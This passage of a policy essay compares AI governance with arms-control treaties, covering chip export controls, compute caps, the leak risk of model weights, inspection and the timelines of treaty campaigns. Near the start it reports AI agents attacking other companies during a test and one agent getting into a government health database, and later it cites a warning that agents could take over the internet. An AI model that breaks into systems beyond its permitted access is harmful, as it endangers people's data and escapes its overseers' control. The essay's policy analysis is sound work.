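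Some of the worst dangers from AI fall into this gap. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked other companies during a test, not after a sale. In September, according to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister revealed that one of the company's agents had got into a government database of health statistics. A model can therefore harm people abroad even if its developer never exported it.

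Controls on chips can limit AI training in countries that have to import them, but not in countries that make their own or have already bought enough. "Chips for Peace", a framework that Hatz describes, tries to address this. Its members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict supplies to non-members. The first commitment would cover domestic AI development, which a treaty on transfers does not.

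A treaty could also limit training directly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Models would still improve under the cap, because better data and methods get more out of the same computing power. Finke mainly asks when governments should raise the cap. None of the eight older agreements the paper surveys, including nuclear, biological and environmental treaties, sets specific conditions for ending the whole agreement.

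A fixed end date for the limits would be easy to verify, but companies could spend the last months preparing to race ahead. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments may not want to leave the decision to outsiders. Finke recommends a fixed period in which a new organisation works out the conditions for lifting the limits, and would let governments withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could resume training before an outsider that had just started building overtook them. By that reasoning, the Arms Trade Treaty's ninety-day notice period would be acceptable, but the mine ban treaty's would be too slow, because it lasts six months and states cannot leave during a war.

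### One leak in a hundred transfers

The risk of diversion is also different when the goods can be copied. As a hypothetical example, if a government approves 100 transfers, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of reaching an unauthorised recipient, the chance of at least one leak is about 87 per cent (1 − 0.98^100).

| Chance that one transfer leaks | At least one leak in 10 transfers | At least one leak in 100 transfers |
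|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |

If each transfer is a crate of 100 rifles, the 87 per cent figure isn't very informative. On average, two crates are diverted and 9,800 of the 10,000 rifles reach the approved buyers. People may die because of the other 200, but the controls have still kept most of the weapons from unapproved buyers. Chips are similar, since a smuggler with 200 of them can't copy them to make 10,000.

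But if each transfer is a copy of a dangerous model's weights, one leak may be enough. The thief can make any number of perfect copies, so the security of the other 99 customers no longer protects anyone. Each transfer would have to be about forty times safer than in the first row to reduce the chance of a leak over 100 transfers to 5 per cent. Cutting the number of recipients to ten helps, but still leaves an 18 per cent chance.

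Real leaks wouldn't be fully independent. If all the recipients used the same flawed security software, their copies might leak together, and the chance of at least one leak would be lower than the table suggests. Some stolen advantages also fade. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so stolen weights might save a Chinese company about that much time. They would stay useful for much longer to someone who wants to make a pathogen.

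### Who would check

The Arms Trade Treaty relies on governments to report on themselves. Wasil and colleagues studied five security agreements and concluded that an AI agreement would need much more than self-reporting. The nuclear and chemical weapons agencies can send inspectors to look for violations. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union, which had joined it, ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed the work. The paper covers the Wassenaar Arrangement but not the Arms Trade Treaty. Its reasoning suggests the treaty is similar to the biological convention, because both depend heavily on what governments choose to disclose.

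Inspectors could count chips and visit data centres, but to check what a company trains on the chips, they would need to see its code, methods and test results, which are valuable secrets. The United States rejected a plan to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention partly because it might expose companies' proprietary information, and AI companies have at least as much to protect.

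Amodei's embedded evaluators are the most concrete answer so far. They would see training as it happens and report incidents, much as bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. The arrangement would give outsiders far more access than the Arms Trade Treaty does, since no party to the treaty has a right to see another's risk assessment. But a company that invites evaluators in can usually choose them. Under an agreement between the United States and China, each government would have to admit evaluators the other trusted, and neither has offered to.

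Inspection also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on the findings. The nuclear agency can only report a violation to its members and the Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. Finke assumes that the members of an AI agreement couldn't switch off one another's data centres, and that they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The Arms Trade Treaty depends on the same motive, and governments with a strong reason to sell weapons have often done so despite the criticism.

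### Few players and little time

Control Arms had to win over most of the world's governments because nearly all of them buy or sell weapons. Frontier AI is much more concentrated. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier companies, so an agreement between a few governments could cover most frontier development, but it would fail if either the United States or China stayed out.

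This weakens the Global Call's argument from the Mine Ban Treaty. That treaty shows that middle-sized countries and campaigners can write a binding agreement without the great powers. But many of its members had mines to destroy, so it had an effect even though the United States did not join. A country without a frontier AI company has no dangerous training to give up, though it could still refuse to host data centres for companies that broke the rules, or help to shame them.

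An agreement limited to the leading states could look like an attempt to keep other countries behind, a criticism that nuclear agreements have also faced. The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology and fills the rest by election, which gives weaker states a say. Sharing the benefits of AI could also make such an agreement easier for other countries to accept. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed regional pools of AI chips that would give countries some basic computing power, according to Xinhua.

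Industry support for limits on AI is stronger in one respect than it was for the Arms Trade Treaty, which British arms makers backed to put foreign competitors under similar rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, although their own products would be the first to face limits. Chip companies would be harder to win over, because an export treaty would directly restrict their sales.

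The arms trade campaign took more than eleven years from its launch to the treaty's entry into force. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over the entire internet. He may be wrong, but even if the danger is five years away, a campaign as long as the arms trade one would finish too late. The landmine ban was much faster but still took almost two and a half years between Canada's invitation and the treaty's entry into force.

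Slowing AI development could give diplomats more time, but a slowdown strong enough to matter would need an agreement. To start without one, three American state legislators who sponsored AI safety laws call on the leading companies to coordinate directly with one another until safety research catches up, in a joint statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Companies could do this faster than governments could write a treaty, though Amodei warns that some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult and would need government support.
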